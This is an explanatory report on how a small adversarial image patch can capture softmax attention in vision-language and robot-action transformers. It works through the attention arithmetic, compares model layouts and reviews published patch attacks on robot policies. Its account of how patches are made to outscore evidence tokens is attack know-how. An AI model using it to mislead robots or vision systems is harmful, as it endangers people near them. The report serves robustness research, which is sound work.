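# Attention hijacking in cross-attention transformers: how a small image region takes attention from the evidence a task needs

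## How these models read an image, and the argument to be tested

Attention hijacking is a proposed way that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language and vision models, can fail when reading an image. A transformer scores each part of the image against what it is currently computing, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the content of the parts. A small part that is irrelevant to the task, such as a printed sticker on a table, may score so high that it takes most of the weight. The parts containing the needed evidence may then get too little weight, causing the model to give a wrong answer or, if it controls a robot, make a wrong movement.

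Part of this argument is arithmetic, and the rest is claims about trained models that could be false. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know something about how attention works and which of two layouts a given model uses. Writing about robots often doesn't distinguish between the layouts.

### Tokens, scores and weights

A transformer works on tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each stand for a piece of the input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For a picture, a network called a vision encoder produces a grid of vectors, and each cell of the grid becomes an image token. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced DETR, a model that finds and labels the objects in a photograph. Its encoder typically shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 32, so an image of 640 by 640 pixels becomes a grid of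 20 by 20, or 400 tokens. DETR's encoder lets every position draw on every other, so each vector ends up with some information from elsewhere in the picture as well as from its own cell.

The form of attention that all the models below use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. An attention layer multiplies tokens by learned matrices to get three kinds of vector. The query expresses what a token looks for, the key is what a source token is matched on, and the value is what the source token passes on when another token attends to it. For query $i$ and source token $j$, the attention score (also known as a logit) is the scaled dot product

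$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then converts scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

For all queries at once, this is

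$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Suppose a robot's query is compared with three image tokens: a mug, the tabletop and the wall behind. The query and keys have four entries each, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) for the mug, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the tabletop and (0, 1, 0, 1) for the wall. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and halving them gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mug's value is (10, 0), the tabletop's (0, 10) and the wall's (5, 5), the output is about (7.1, 2.9), with most of it coming from the mug.

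In this example, the keys determined the weights, and the values did not affect them. If the mug's value had been (0, 0), the mug would still have received 0.67 of the weight but contributed nothing to the output. A query's attention mass on a set of tokens is the sum of the weights it gives them. Attention mass alone is not enough to tell what content those tokens contributed to the output.

A transformer repeats this operation many times. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention computations, called heads, side by side in each attention layer, and each head had its own matrices and weights. Their model had six layers in the part that reads the input and six in the part that writes the output. Each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector, so a token that gains nothing useful in one layer still keeps the information it had. "The attention on the sticker" is therefore a separate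 number for every query in every head of every layer, and a heat map of attention usually shows an average over some selection of these numbers.

### Two layouts under one name

In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Carion and colleagues treat self-attention, in which all three come from the same sequence, as a special case of the same function. Attention hijacking depends on which tokens appear in the denominator of the softmax, because only those compete for weight.

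DETR's decoder is a clear example of cross-attention. It starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either a labelled box or a "no object" prediction. In every decoder layer, the object queries attend to one another and, in a separate step, to the encoded image. The softmax in that second step normalizes over image tokens only, so a region can gain attention weight only if other regions of the same image lose it.

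*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, brought this layout to vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The team froze a trained language model and inserted new cross-attention layers between its existing layers. In the new layers, queries come from the text, and keys and values come from the image. A learned gate scales each new layer's output and starts at zero, so that the new layers don't alter the language model when training begins. Before these layers use an image, Flamingo compresses it into 64 visual tokens, using a module whose learned queries cross-attend to the full set of image features. Each token can combine information from anywhere in the image, so it need not correspond to a single region. A small region would therefore have to take attention inside that module, before the text attends to the visual tokens.

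A current model of this family ties its visual tokens more closely to places in the image. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a 48-layer language model in which 12 layers, one in every four, take in the image through gated cross-attention. The other 36 process only text. Each visual token pools a two-by-two block of the encoder's grid, and its key carries coordinates for time, height and width.

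Most recent vision-language models do something else, as Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, point out. They insert the image tokens into the text sequence and let ordinary self-attention handle everything together. Böhle and colleagues set the two layouts side by side. Let $x_1 \dots x_T$ be text tokens and $y_1 \dots y_N$ the tokens of an image that arrives after position $K$. Writing MHA for multi-head attention, with the query before the bar and the tokens it reads after it, the latest text token computes

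$$\text{cross-attention:}\quad \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid y_1 \dots y_N)$$

$$\text{insertion:}\quad \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_1 \dots x_K\, y_1 \dots y_N\, x_{K+1} \dots x_T).$$

With insertion, words and image tokens share one softmax and compete for the same attention weight, so joint self-attention is a better name for it. Adding one word with a score of 1 to the mug example raises the sum of the exponentials to 13.83, lowers the mug's weight from 0.67 to 0.53, and lowers the combined weight of the three image tokens from 1 to 0.80. In a cross-attention layer that attends only to the image, their combined weight stays at 1 whatever the text contains.

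Plain cross-attention leaves the image tokens as the encoder produced them, whereas with insertion every layer of the language model updates them along with the words. Insertion therefore gives the content of one region more chances to spread into other tokens.

Some designs sit in between. Böhle and colleagues tried a variant in which text tokens attend to the last image and to the text since that image in a single operation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes T5Gemma 2, which has a separate encoder and decoder, as in classical cross-attention. However, each decoder layer attends to its own earlier states and to all the encoder's outputs under one normalisation, which is called merged attention. A layer's label is therefore a poor guide to which tokens compete for attention, and one has to check which tokens the softmax denominator includes.

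### How robot models read their cameras

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Two open models appear repeatedly in research on attention hijacking, and both use joint self-attention.

*OpenVLA* (2024) presented a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. It is a vision-language model further trained to output actions as tokens, as it does words. Each action has seven numbers, and the model sorts each number into one of 256 bins, each with its own token. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), two vision encoders each produce 256 patch embeddings, which the model joins pairwise into 256 image tokens and places in one sequence with the words of the instruction. Llama 2, a decoder-only language model with no cross-attention layers, then processes the whole sequence.

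π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attached a smaller set of weights, the action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a chunk of 50 future actions. All tokens sit in one transformer, divided into three blocks: the camera images and the instruction, then the robot's joint positions, then the actions. Within a block every token can attend to every other, so image and language tokens attend to one another. No token can attend to a later block. Action tokens come last and can attend to everything. When an action token reads the cameras, its softmax therefore also covers the instruction, the joint positions and the other action tokens.

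Later models use the same design. *π0.5* (2025) states that the vision-language part and the action expert interact only through self-attention. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports the same three blocks, and in *τ0-VLA* (2026) action tokens and backbone tokens interact through joint attention.

Some robot policies do use true cross-attention. Black and colleagues trained a smaller comparison model, π0-small, whose action expert cross-attends to the outputs of a separate observation encoder. But the observation includes both the instruction and the images, so words and image tokens probably still share a softmax denominator. RoboFlamingo's layout is related to Flamingo's, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists the policy as built on the open-source model OpenFlamingo.

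Although π0's layout isn't strictly cross-attention, the name is understandable because information flows one way, from images and words to actions. The model can also compute the observation's keys and values once and reuse them in all ten refinement steps, much as a decoder reuses an encoder's output. The name fits OpenVLA less well, but *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes OpenVLA as a representative cross-attention-based model and gives its attention as a softmax of action queries over visual keys alone. That formula fits DETR's decoder, but it omits the instruction tokens that share OpenVLA's softmax denominator. A captured image region could take some of its attention weight from those tokens.

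### The sticker and the phrase

An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model fail. The attacker changes nothing outside that region. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal patch as a single patch, below a fixed area limit, that should work across scenes, moments and positions in the frame. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0 with a square of two to three centimetres on the robot's gripper. The square covers about 2% of the wrist camera's picture, or roughly the area of five tokens on a grid of 256.

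Yin and Zhang use "attention hijacking" to describe a patch drawing the attention of a robot's action queries away from the gripper and the target object. Lu and colleagues use "hijacking" for attention from text tokens to image tokens. They correctly describe OpenVLA as processing a single concatenated sequence, but their measure uses only the text-to-image weights, rescaled to sum to one over the image. It therefore gives the patch's share of the attention on the image. That share can rise even when the patch's weight in the model's own softmax does not, provided the image as a whole loses weight to the text.

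*Attention Hijacking* (2026) uses the phrase differently. Its attack aims to make a vision-language model give a chosen response whatever the user asks, by strengthening the influence of image tokens on the response and weakening that of the text. The attack does not depend on a small region taking attention from the rest of the image.

This report uses "attention capture" to mean a large rise in the attention mass on a region that the task does not need. Capture may leave the model's output unchanged. "Attention hijacking" is capture that changes the output, usually because an attacker arranged it.

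### The argument in six premises

This report tests the claim that a small, irrelevant region can make a model fail by taking attention from the evidence the task needs. Yin and Zhang come close to deriving this claim from normalisation alone, but it does not follow from normalisation alone. Let $P$ be the tokens of the small region and $E$ the tokens that hold the evidence.

1. The weights sum to one. For each query, in each head and layer, the mass on $P$, the mass on $E$ and the mass on all remaining tokens add up to exactly 1.

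2. A small region can score highest for the queries that matter. Which queries matter depends on the model: object queries in DETR, text tokens in Flamingo, action tokens in π0. The scores on $P$ must be high enough to outweigh a far larger number of other tokens.

3. The weight that the region gains comes from task-relevant tokens. A rise on $P$ must appear as a fall on $E$, and not merely as a fall on blank wall, on the instruction, or on the tokens known as attention sinks, which regularly receive high weight but contribute little to the output.

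4. Less weight on those tokens means less of their evidence in the output. The evidence enters a head's output as $\sum_{j \in E} a_{ij} v_j$. The premise is that this sum shrinks in a way that matters, and that the model does not hold the same evidence somewhere else.

5. This happens in heads and layers that drive the output. Capture in a head that the answer or the action does not depend on would be harmless.

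6. The loss causes the failure. If the evidence had kept its weight, with everything else about the patched image unchanged, the model would have succeeded.

These premises need different kinds of support. The weights sum to one by the definition of softmax, so that premise needs no experiment. Anyone with access to a model's internals can measure how high a region scores and which tokens lose weight when it gains. The last two premises are about causes. A map of attention weights cannot settle them, because it shows where the weight went without showing what the output depended on.

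The argument also has a rival that predicts nearly the same attention maps. When a region captures attention, other tokens lose weight (displacement), and the region passes on its own content through its values (injection). In the mug example, a sticker that took nine tenths of the weight would leave little of the mug in the output and fill it with whatever the sticker's value vector holds. An attacker who can shape the pixels has some control over that vector as well as over the key. A robot might then miss the mug because too little information about it reached the output, or because the sticker's content pushed the arm elsewhere. The full argument holds only if displacement causes the failure. If injection causes it, a region can still hijack attention in the sense defined above, but the loss of attention to the evidence would not explain why the model fails. A defence that only restored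 weight to the mug might then leave the sticker's content in the output.

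## What follows from weights that sum to one

The first premise, that attention weights sum to one, is true by definition. It determines how large a score advantage a region needs to take a given share of the attention, and how much attention each of the other tokens loses if their scores stay the same.

### How far ahead a region has to score

Suppose a softmax covers $N$ tokens and $m$ of them belong to the region. Let all the tokens outside the region share one score, and let all those inside it score higher by $\Delta$. The shared part cancels between the top and bottom of the softmax, which leaves the region with an attention mass of

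$$p = \frac{m e^{\Delta}}{m e^{\Delta} + N - m}.$$

Solving for the advantage gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{N-m}{m} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A standard vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels each. One of these tokens needs a score advantage of about 5.3 over the others to take half the attention, and about 9.9 to take 99%. In a grid of 256 tokens, such as OpenVLA's, the nine tokens in a three-by-three block each need an advantage of about 3.3 to take half the attention together. Five tokens, roughly the area of the sticker that Tae and Lee put on a robot's gripper, each need about 3.9. For comparison, the mug in the earlier example had an advantage of 2 over the wall.

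The required score advantage depends on token counts only through a logarithm, so doubling the number of tokens outside the region raises it by 0.69. Increasing the region's share of attention from 10% to 90% requires an additional 4.4 in score, whatever the size of the region or the image. The model's layout also barely changes these figures. If 44 words of instruction join the 256 image tokens at the background score, the nine-token block needs an advantage of 3.5 instead of 3.3.

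The region competes with the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, and because real scores are not all equal, a few high ones can dominate that sum. With 196 tokens again, a single evidence token that scores 5 above the plain background holds about 43% of the mass. A sticker elsewhere in the image then needs to score 5.8 above the background to take half, up from 5.3. If an attention sink that holds 95% of the mass replaces the evidence, the sticker needs about 8.3. A head that already attends sharply to something is harder to capture, though not by much.

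### Temperature, score range and token count

Dividing every score by a number $\theta$, called the temperature, before the softmax replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta/\theta$ in the formula. (The $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the definition of the attention score has the same effect.) For the single token that takes half of the attention in a 196-token grid, doubling the temperature cuts its share to 7%, and halving it raises the share to 99.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's share approaches 100%, however small its lead. But temperature rescales every score, so raising it to weaken the sticker's effect also makes the model attend less sharply to the mug.

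Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, worked out how far softmax can concentrate at all. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores. They proved that every weight must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le a_j \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

If the gap between scores stays bounded while the input grows, every weight shrinks towards zero. The paper reports this effect in a small model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model's attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as the number of items repeatedly doubled. The paper presents this as a limit on useful attention, but it limits capture just as much. On a long enough input, a region of fixed size cannot hold a large share of the attention unless its scores leave their usual range.

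The usual gap is large enough for one token to take most of the mass on a small grid. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma language models and recorded the gap in every head. It averaged 5.69 in the two-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the seven-billion one. With a gap of 5.69, one token could take at most about 60% of the mass on a 196-token grid, and about 7% among 4,000 tokens. Across heads in the smaller model, the gap ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, and at 14.78 one token could take nearly all the mass at either length. These figures come from ordinary text, so they are only a rough guide to camera images, and an attacker's pixels may push scores beyond their normal range.

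There is a ceiling, however. Veličković and colleagues also showed that

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i \lVert x_i\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, $y$ is the token asking and the $x_i$ are the tokens it reads. Many transformers normalise the lengths of these vectors just before computing queries and keys. In such a model the trained matrices cap the score advantage, and no choice of pixels can raise it without limit. Whether a patch can get near the cap is a separate matter, which belongs with the second premise.

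### What the other tokens lose

Suppose the region's scores rise and all the other scores stay as they were. The exponentials outside the region are then unchanged, and only the total in the denominator grows. If the region's mass goes from $p$ to $p'$, every token $j$ outside it shrinks by the same factor:

$$\frac{a'_j}{a_j} = \frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

In the mug example, suppose a sticker on the wall raises the wall's score from 0 to 5. The wall's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.94, while the mug's falls from 0.67 to 0.05 and the tabletop's from 0.24 to 0.02. Both the mug and the tabletop shrink to 7% of their original weight, so the mug still gets 2.7 times as much weight as the tabletop. Because the remaining tokens keep their relative weights, a heat map that left out the sticker and rescaled the rest would look exactly as it did before.

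This gives a simple check on any real attack. The ratio of the weights on two tokens outside the patch is $e^{s_j - s_k}$, which does not include the patch's score. If that ratio changes when the patch appears, the patch has also altered the query or the other tokens' keys, so it is doing more than taking weight from the other tokens. This will often happen, because vision encoders let each position draw on the others, and from the second layer onwards queries and keys already carry the results of earlier attention. The shrink factor is exact for one softmax with the other scores held fixed, but it is only a baseline for a whole network.

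When one region gains attention, the others lose weight in proportion to what they held, so most of the gain may come from regions other than the evidence. Suppose a sink holds 80% of the weight and the evidence holds 5%. If another region rises from almost nothing to 50%, it takes 40 percentage points from the sink and 2.5 from the evidence. The evidence still loses half its weight, and whether that matters depends on what the head was doing with it.

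The same algebra splits a head's output in two. Let $r$ be the average of the values outside the region, with each token counted by its share of the outside mass, and let $v_P$ be the corresponding average inside. Then

$$o = (1-p)\,r + p\,v_P.$$

If the outside tokens' scores and values are fixed, $r$ stays the same, and raising $p$ moves the output in a straight line from $r$ towards $v_P$. Raising $p$ both shrinks the $r$ term, which is displacement, and increases the $v_P$ term, which is injection. If $v_P$ equalled $r$, the region could take 99% of the attention mass without changing the output. If $v_P$ were zero, the output would keep its direction and only get shorter. The sum-to-one constraint therefore guarantees displacement, but the harm depends on the values, which the constraint does not restrict.

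### Attention rules without the constraint

Softmax is the usual way to turn scores into weights, but there are others, and comparing them shows which effects come from the shared sum. Applying a function to each score separately removes the competition between tokens, as *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) notes. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, with an offset that depends on the number of tokens:

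$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ij}-\ln n)}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+n}.$$

This rule uses the number of tokens but not the other tokens' scores. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) used an even simpler rule, which sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides by the sequence length.

A third approach keeps softmax and adds a constant to its denominator. The constant behaves like an extra token whose value is zero, so any weight it takes adds nothing to the output. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller that used a constant of 1, and note that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learn the constant for each head.

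The table below shows one case worked out by hand. All 196 tokens start with equal scores (0, or 1 for ReLU), and then one token's score rises by 5.3. The null slot starts with half the attention mass.

| Rule | Total weight on the other 195 tokens, before | After | Weight on the raised token, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax with a null slot | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
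| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| ReLU divided by length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The other tokens lose no weight under the sigmoid and ReLU rules. The ReLU figure is small because the weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially, though a model trained with ReLU attention would probably learn larger scores to compensate.

The null slot is an intermediate case. It absorbs some of the loss, so the other tokens keep two thirds of their weight, compared with half under plain softmax. But they started with less, and the raised token still weighs as much as all of them together. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* that, in general, a null slot weakens the contribution of the real tokens while preserving their relative shares. A head can therefore attend to nothing, but one token can still outweigh another.

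Bae and colleagues wanted more control than that, and proposed multiplying the softmax weights by a factor $\alpha$, computed from the token that is asking, and then adding the same small amount to each:

$$a_{ij} = \alpha_i\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j + \frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha_i}{N},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is a running average of $\alpha$. They describe this as relaxing the unit sum. Summing their formula over all $N$ keys gives $\bar\alpha$, however, so for a query that reads every key the total is still a fixed number, just not one. (It does vary for a query that reads only part of the sequence, as most queries in a language model do.) A token still loses weight when another gains it, by an amount scaled by $\alpha$. In their language models of up to three billion parameters the change improved average accuracy on reasoning tasks, from 60.8% to 62.4% at the largest size. Gating, which multiplies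 a head's finished output by a learned factor, leaves the competition inside the head untouched, as they also point out.

Attention can work well without this constraint. Ramapuram and colleagues matched softmax with sigmoid attention in image classification, speech recognition and language modelling. At seven billion parameters, their sigmoid model averaged 59.6% on language benchmarks, against 59.0% for softmax. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* reports that ReLU attention approached or matched softmax across small to large image models when it was divided by sequence length. That divisor doesn't depend on the scores, so it doesn't reintroduce competition between tokens.

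Ramapuram and colleagues also compared how sharply each rule's output can change when its input changes slightly. If all token vectors have length at most $R$, the worst case for sigmoid attention grows like $R^2$. For softmax, the worst case grows at least like $R^2 e^{cR^2}$, for some positive constant $c$. An attacker looks for bad cases, so worst-case results are more relevant here than elsewhere. Still, both rules stayed far below their worst cases on the inputs the team measured. A bound for small changes is also of little use in predicting the effect of a sticker that replaces a whole patch of the scene.

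### Why softmax models concentrate attention with no attacker present

A head with nothing to contribute still has a full unit of weight to place. Luo and colleagues give a bound that shows where it goes. Suppose one token's value has length at most $c_0$, and all the other values extend at least $c_1$ in some common direction. If the head's output must have length at most $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below $c_1$, the weight on the near-empty token must be at least

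$$\frac{c_1-\epsilon}{c_0+c_1}.$$

With $c_1 = 1$, $c_0 = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the head has to put at least 86% of its attention on a sink to keep its output small.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, removes the assumption about values and shows that one kind of task has no other solution. Each sequence opens with a fixed start token, and a trigger token appears at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens up to that point, excluding the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that any one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with probability as near to one as desired, put almost all its weight on the start token at every position other than the trigger.

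The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at a position where the output should be zero, a fixed amount of weight fell on ordinary tokens. The value matrix would then have to map those tokens to nearly zero. But the same matrix is used at the trigger position, where the output has to depend on the content of the ordinary tokens. Two sequences that differ only in one of these tokens would therefore produce nearly the same output at the trigger, although their correct answers differ. Only the start token can take the weight without causing this contradiction, because its content never changes.

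For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer forms a sink at some position. ReLU attention does not need a sink, because its weights can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with zero weight on the start token. The softmax proof also extends to any rule whose total weight never drops below some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises the weight on another. The total therefore need not equal one. The sink forms because the total cannot fall to zero, and a null slot removes that constraint by letting the total on real tokens reach zero.

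Ran-Milo's experiments, which used sequences of 16 tokens, agreed with the theory. One-layer softmax models put nearly all their weight on the start token wherever the trigger was absent, while ReLU models solved the task with almost no weight on that token. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, most heads formed sinks, but at least one did not. The task is artificial, but it resembles behaviour that others had found in large language models. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

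A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained otherwise similar language models with different attention rules and measured how often the first token became a sink. The rate was 18.18% with softmax and 0.44% with a plain sigmoid. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to one, raised the rate to 30.24%. The models predicted text about equally well, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that the shared denominator, not the exponential, produces sinks.

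Need is not the whole explanation, because training also pushes softmax towards concentration when a task could do without it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a stripped-down head in which the scores and the values are both free parameters. Let $s_i$ be the weight on token $i$, and let $u_i$ measure how much that token's value helps towards the right answer. Under a standard classification loss, training changes them at rates proportional to

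$$\dot a_i \propto s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big), \qquad \dot u_i \propto s_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the score. A token that helps more than the weighted average gains score. A token with more weight gets larger updates to its value, and so comes to help more. The two effects feed each other, and Varre and colleagues proved that the weights end up one-hot, with everything on a single token, even though many evenly spread solutions would do equally well. Their guarantee is slow, as it tightens only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss the pressure dies away sooner and the concentration stays partial.

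The average in the first expression comes from the normalisation. Varre and colleagues saw no such collapse with sigmoid or ReLU weights, but it could return when they divided the squared scores by their sum. They also compared the seven-billion-parameter softmax and sigmoid models that Ramapuram's team had released, using 1,000 text samples. The softmax heads gave a much larger share of their weight to the top-scoring token. Sinks also depend on the task. When Varre and colleagues trained small transformers to complete a repeated pair of tokens, and did not penalise wrong predictions on the random tokens before it, almost no sinks formed under any weighting rule. That fits Ran-Milo's account, in which sinks come from having to produce a steady default output. The two explanations cover different cases, and both probably operate in large models.

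One of their experiments comes close to an attack. They trained classifiers on short sequences in which any single token was enough to identify the class, then replaced the most-attended token with the most-attended token from a sequence of another class. A softmax model with one layer and one head often switched its answer, even though all the remaining tokens still indicated the right class. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads attended most to different tokens. The new token carried evidence for the wrong class, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of displacement from that of injection. It does suggest that a large model will be much harder to hijack through one head than the arithmetic for one softmax implies.

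### Where competition can come back

Attention hijacking still appears possible with sigmoid or ReLU attention. The following argument is derived from the formulas above and is not a published finding.

A head's output is the sum of the evidence's contribution $\sum_{j\in E} a_j v_j$, the patch's contribution $\sum_{j\in P} a_j v_j$, and the contribution of the remaining tokens. With unnormalised weights, a higher score on the patch doesn't change the evidence's contribution, so the patch no longer displaces the evidence directly. The patch's own contribution still grows, and it may grow further than softmax would allow. Sigmoid caps each token's weight at 1 but doesn't cap the total. On a grid of 256 tokens, with a sigmoid bias of $-\log 256$, nine patch tokens near the maximum weight would carry about 9 units in total, while the other 247, at a score of 0, would carry less than 1. ReLU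 doesn't cap even a single token's weight. If an attack works by passing the patch's own content to the model, removing the sum-to-one constraint could make the attack more effective.

Displacement can also recur later in the network. Most transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before each layer, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, show that language models use this rescaling in normal operation. A few dimensions carry very large values, which cause the normalisation to scale down all the others. A patch could have a similar effect. Suppose the evidence adds a vector of length 1 and the patch adds one of length 3 at right angles to it. Their sum has length 3.16, so after rescaling the evidence's part is only 32% of what it would have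 been alone. In practice, the sum also includes the token's existing vector, which reduces the effect. If that vector has length 10 and is at right angles to both, the evidence loses only about 4%.

Unlike competition under softmax, this later competition depends on how much content the patch passes on. A patch token with a zero value vector still takes weight from the evidence under softmax, but under sigmoid attention it adds nothing to the output, so RMSNorm has nothing extra to scale down.

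Normalisation can also undo displacement. To stabilise sigmoid attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens, Ramapuram and colleagues normalised the attention output before adding that output to the token's vector, and they tested softmax models with the same extra layer. Suppose an empty patch captures 90% of the attention mass in one of these softmax models. The output shrinks to about a tenth of its length but keeps its direction, and the extra layer stretches it back. The capture would have almost no effect in a model with a single head, but if there were several heads, the captured one would still count for less than the others.

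Other designs add competition on purpose. The attention-residual models that Luo and colleagues study use a second softmax to decide how much each earlier layer contributes to the next, so layers compete for weight just as tokens do. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers of a two-billion-parameter language model with a function that treats each entry of the vector separately. Training diverged at the usual learning rate. It converged at only one rate, with a final loss of 2.216, against 1.964 for the ordinary model. Adding learned gates to both the attention and the replacement layers reduced the loss to 1.969.

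## How a small region comes to score highest

Softmax determines how large a lead a region needs, but some arrangement of pixels must also be able to produce that lead. A lead for a single query is rarely enough, because most image models compute a query for every token and the answer draws on many of them. An attacker who controls a small patch can change the patch's key but has much less influence over queries from the rest of the image. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether one key can match many queries.

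### One key for many queries

One key can match many queries only if the queries have a direction in common. For example, if three queries are (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), adding (2, 0) to a key raises its dot product with all three by 6. If the queries are instead (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3), the same change raises one dot product by 6, lowers another by 6 and leaves the third unchanged.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that trained image models can have such a direction. They plotted the queries and keys of attention heads in DETR, the object detector described earlier, and found that the queries formed one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. A patch that moves its own key towards the query cluster becomes the best match for most queries at once. ("Towards" is approximate. A dot product also grows with length, so a key that went past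 the cluster in the same direction would score higher still.)

To find out when this works, the team built a controlled setting without images. Each token is a random vector of $d$ entries with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies it by $-w$ and the key matrix by $w$, so the queries and keys cluster on opposite sides of zero. The attacker may change each entry of one token by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeds if at least 95% of queries give that token at least 0.99 of their attention weight. The attack needed a smaller $\epsilon$ when the projection weights $w$ were larger, the tokens had more dimensions $d$, or the input mean $\mu$ was further from zero.

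The setting is simple enough to work out by hand why. If the attacker lowers every entry of the token by $\epsilon$, its score with the query from token $x_i$ rises by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{w^2\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} x_{ic},$$

which averages $w^2\epsilon\,\mu\sqrt d$ across queries, with a standard deviation of $w^2\epsilon$. Larger weights amplify any change, and more dimensions let many small changes add up. The mean determines whether the queries respond together. With $\mu = 0$, the score rises for about half of the queries and falls for the rest. With $\mu = 1$ and 64 dimensions, the average rise is eight times the standard deviation, so the score rises for practically every query.

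Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained models usually meet all three conditions. Heads have many dimensions by design. The normalisation layers before attention add learned offsets, so their outputs rarely have a mean of zero, and many implementations also add offsets to the queries and keys. They measured the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^{T}$ as a stand-in for $w^2$. This value is the greatest factor by which the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector.

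They did so for DETR and for two image classifiers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, which are vision transformers with one token for each square of the image. ViT relies on pretraining with a larger dataset, while DeiT relies on heavy data augmentation. With random starting weights, the first layer of a model of this size had a largest singular value of 0.8. After training, the first-layer value was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, and the sixth-layer values were 4.8 and 29. In DETR's encoder, training raised the value from about 1.3 to 7.9 in the first layer and 50 in the fifth. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adds that, in a vision transformer trained with labels, a few top singular directions account for most of the interaction between queries and keys. Moving a key along one of these directions changes its scores far more than moving it in another direction.

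Trained matrices also limit how large a score advantage can be. A normalised vector of 768 entries, the width of ViT-B, has a length of about 28 before any learned rescaling. With a singular value of 5 and heads of 64 dimensions, the largest possible score would be about 480. Learned rescaling may lower this a lot, but a patch needs a lead of only about ten to take nearly all the weight.

However, large singular values don't predict which models an attacker can fool. DeiT-B's values were roughly three to eight times as large as ViT-B's in each of the six layers, yet DeiT-B resisted the team's patches much better. In DETR, the team attacked the first encoder layer, whose value was the smallest of the six. They suspected that layer was vulnerable because the convolutional network feeding it produces large activations, and longer input vectors raise scores as larger matrices do.

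### Why ordinary attacks miss this

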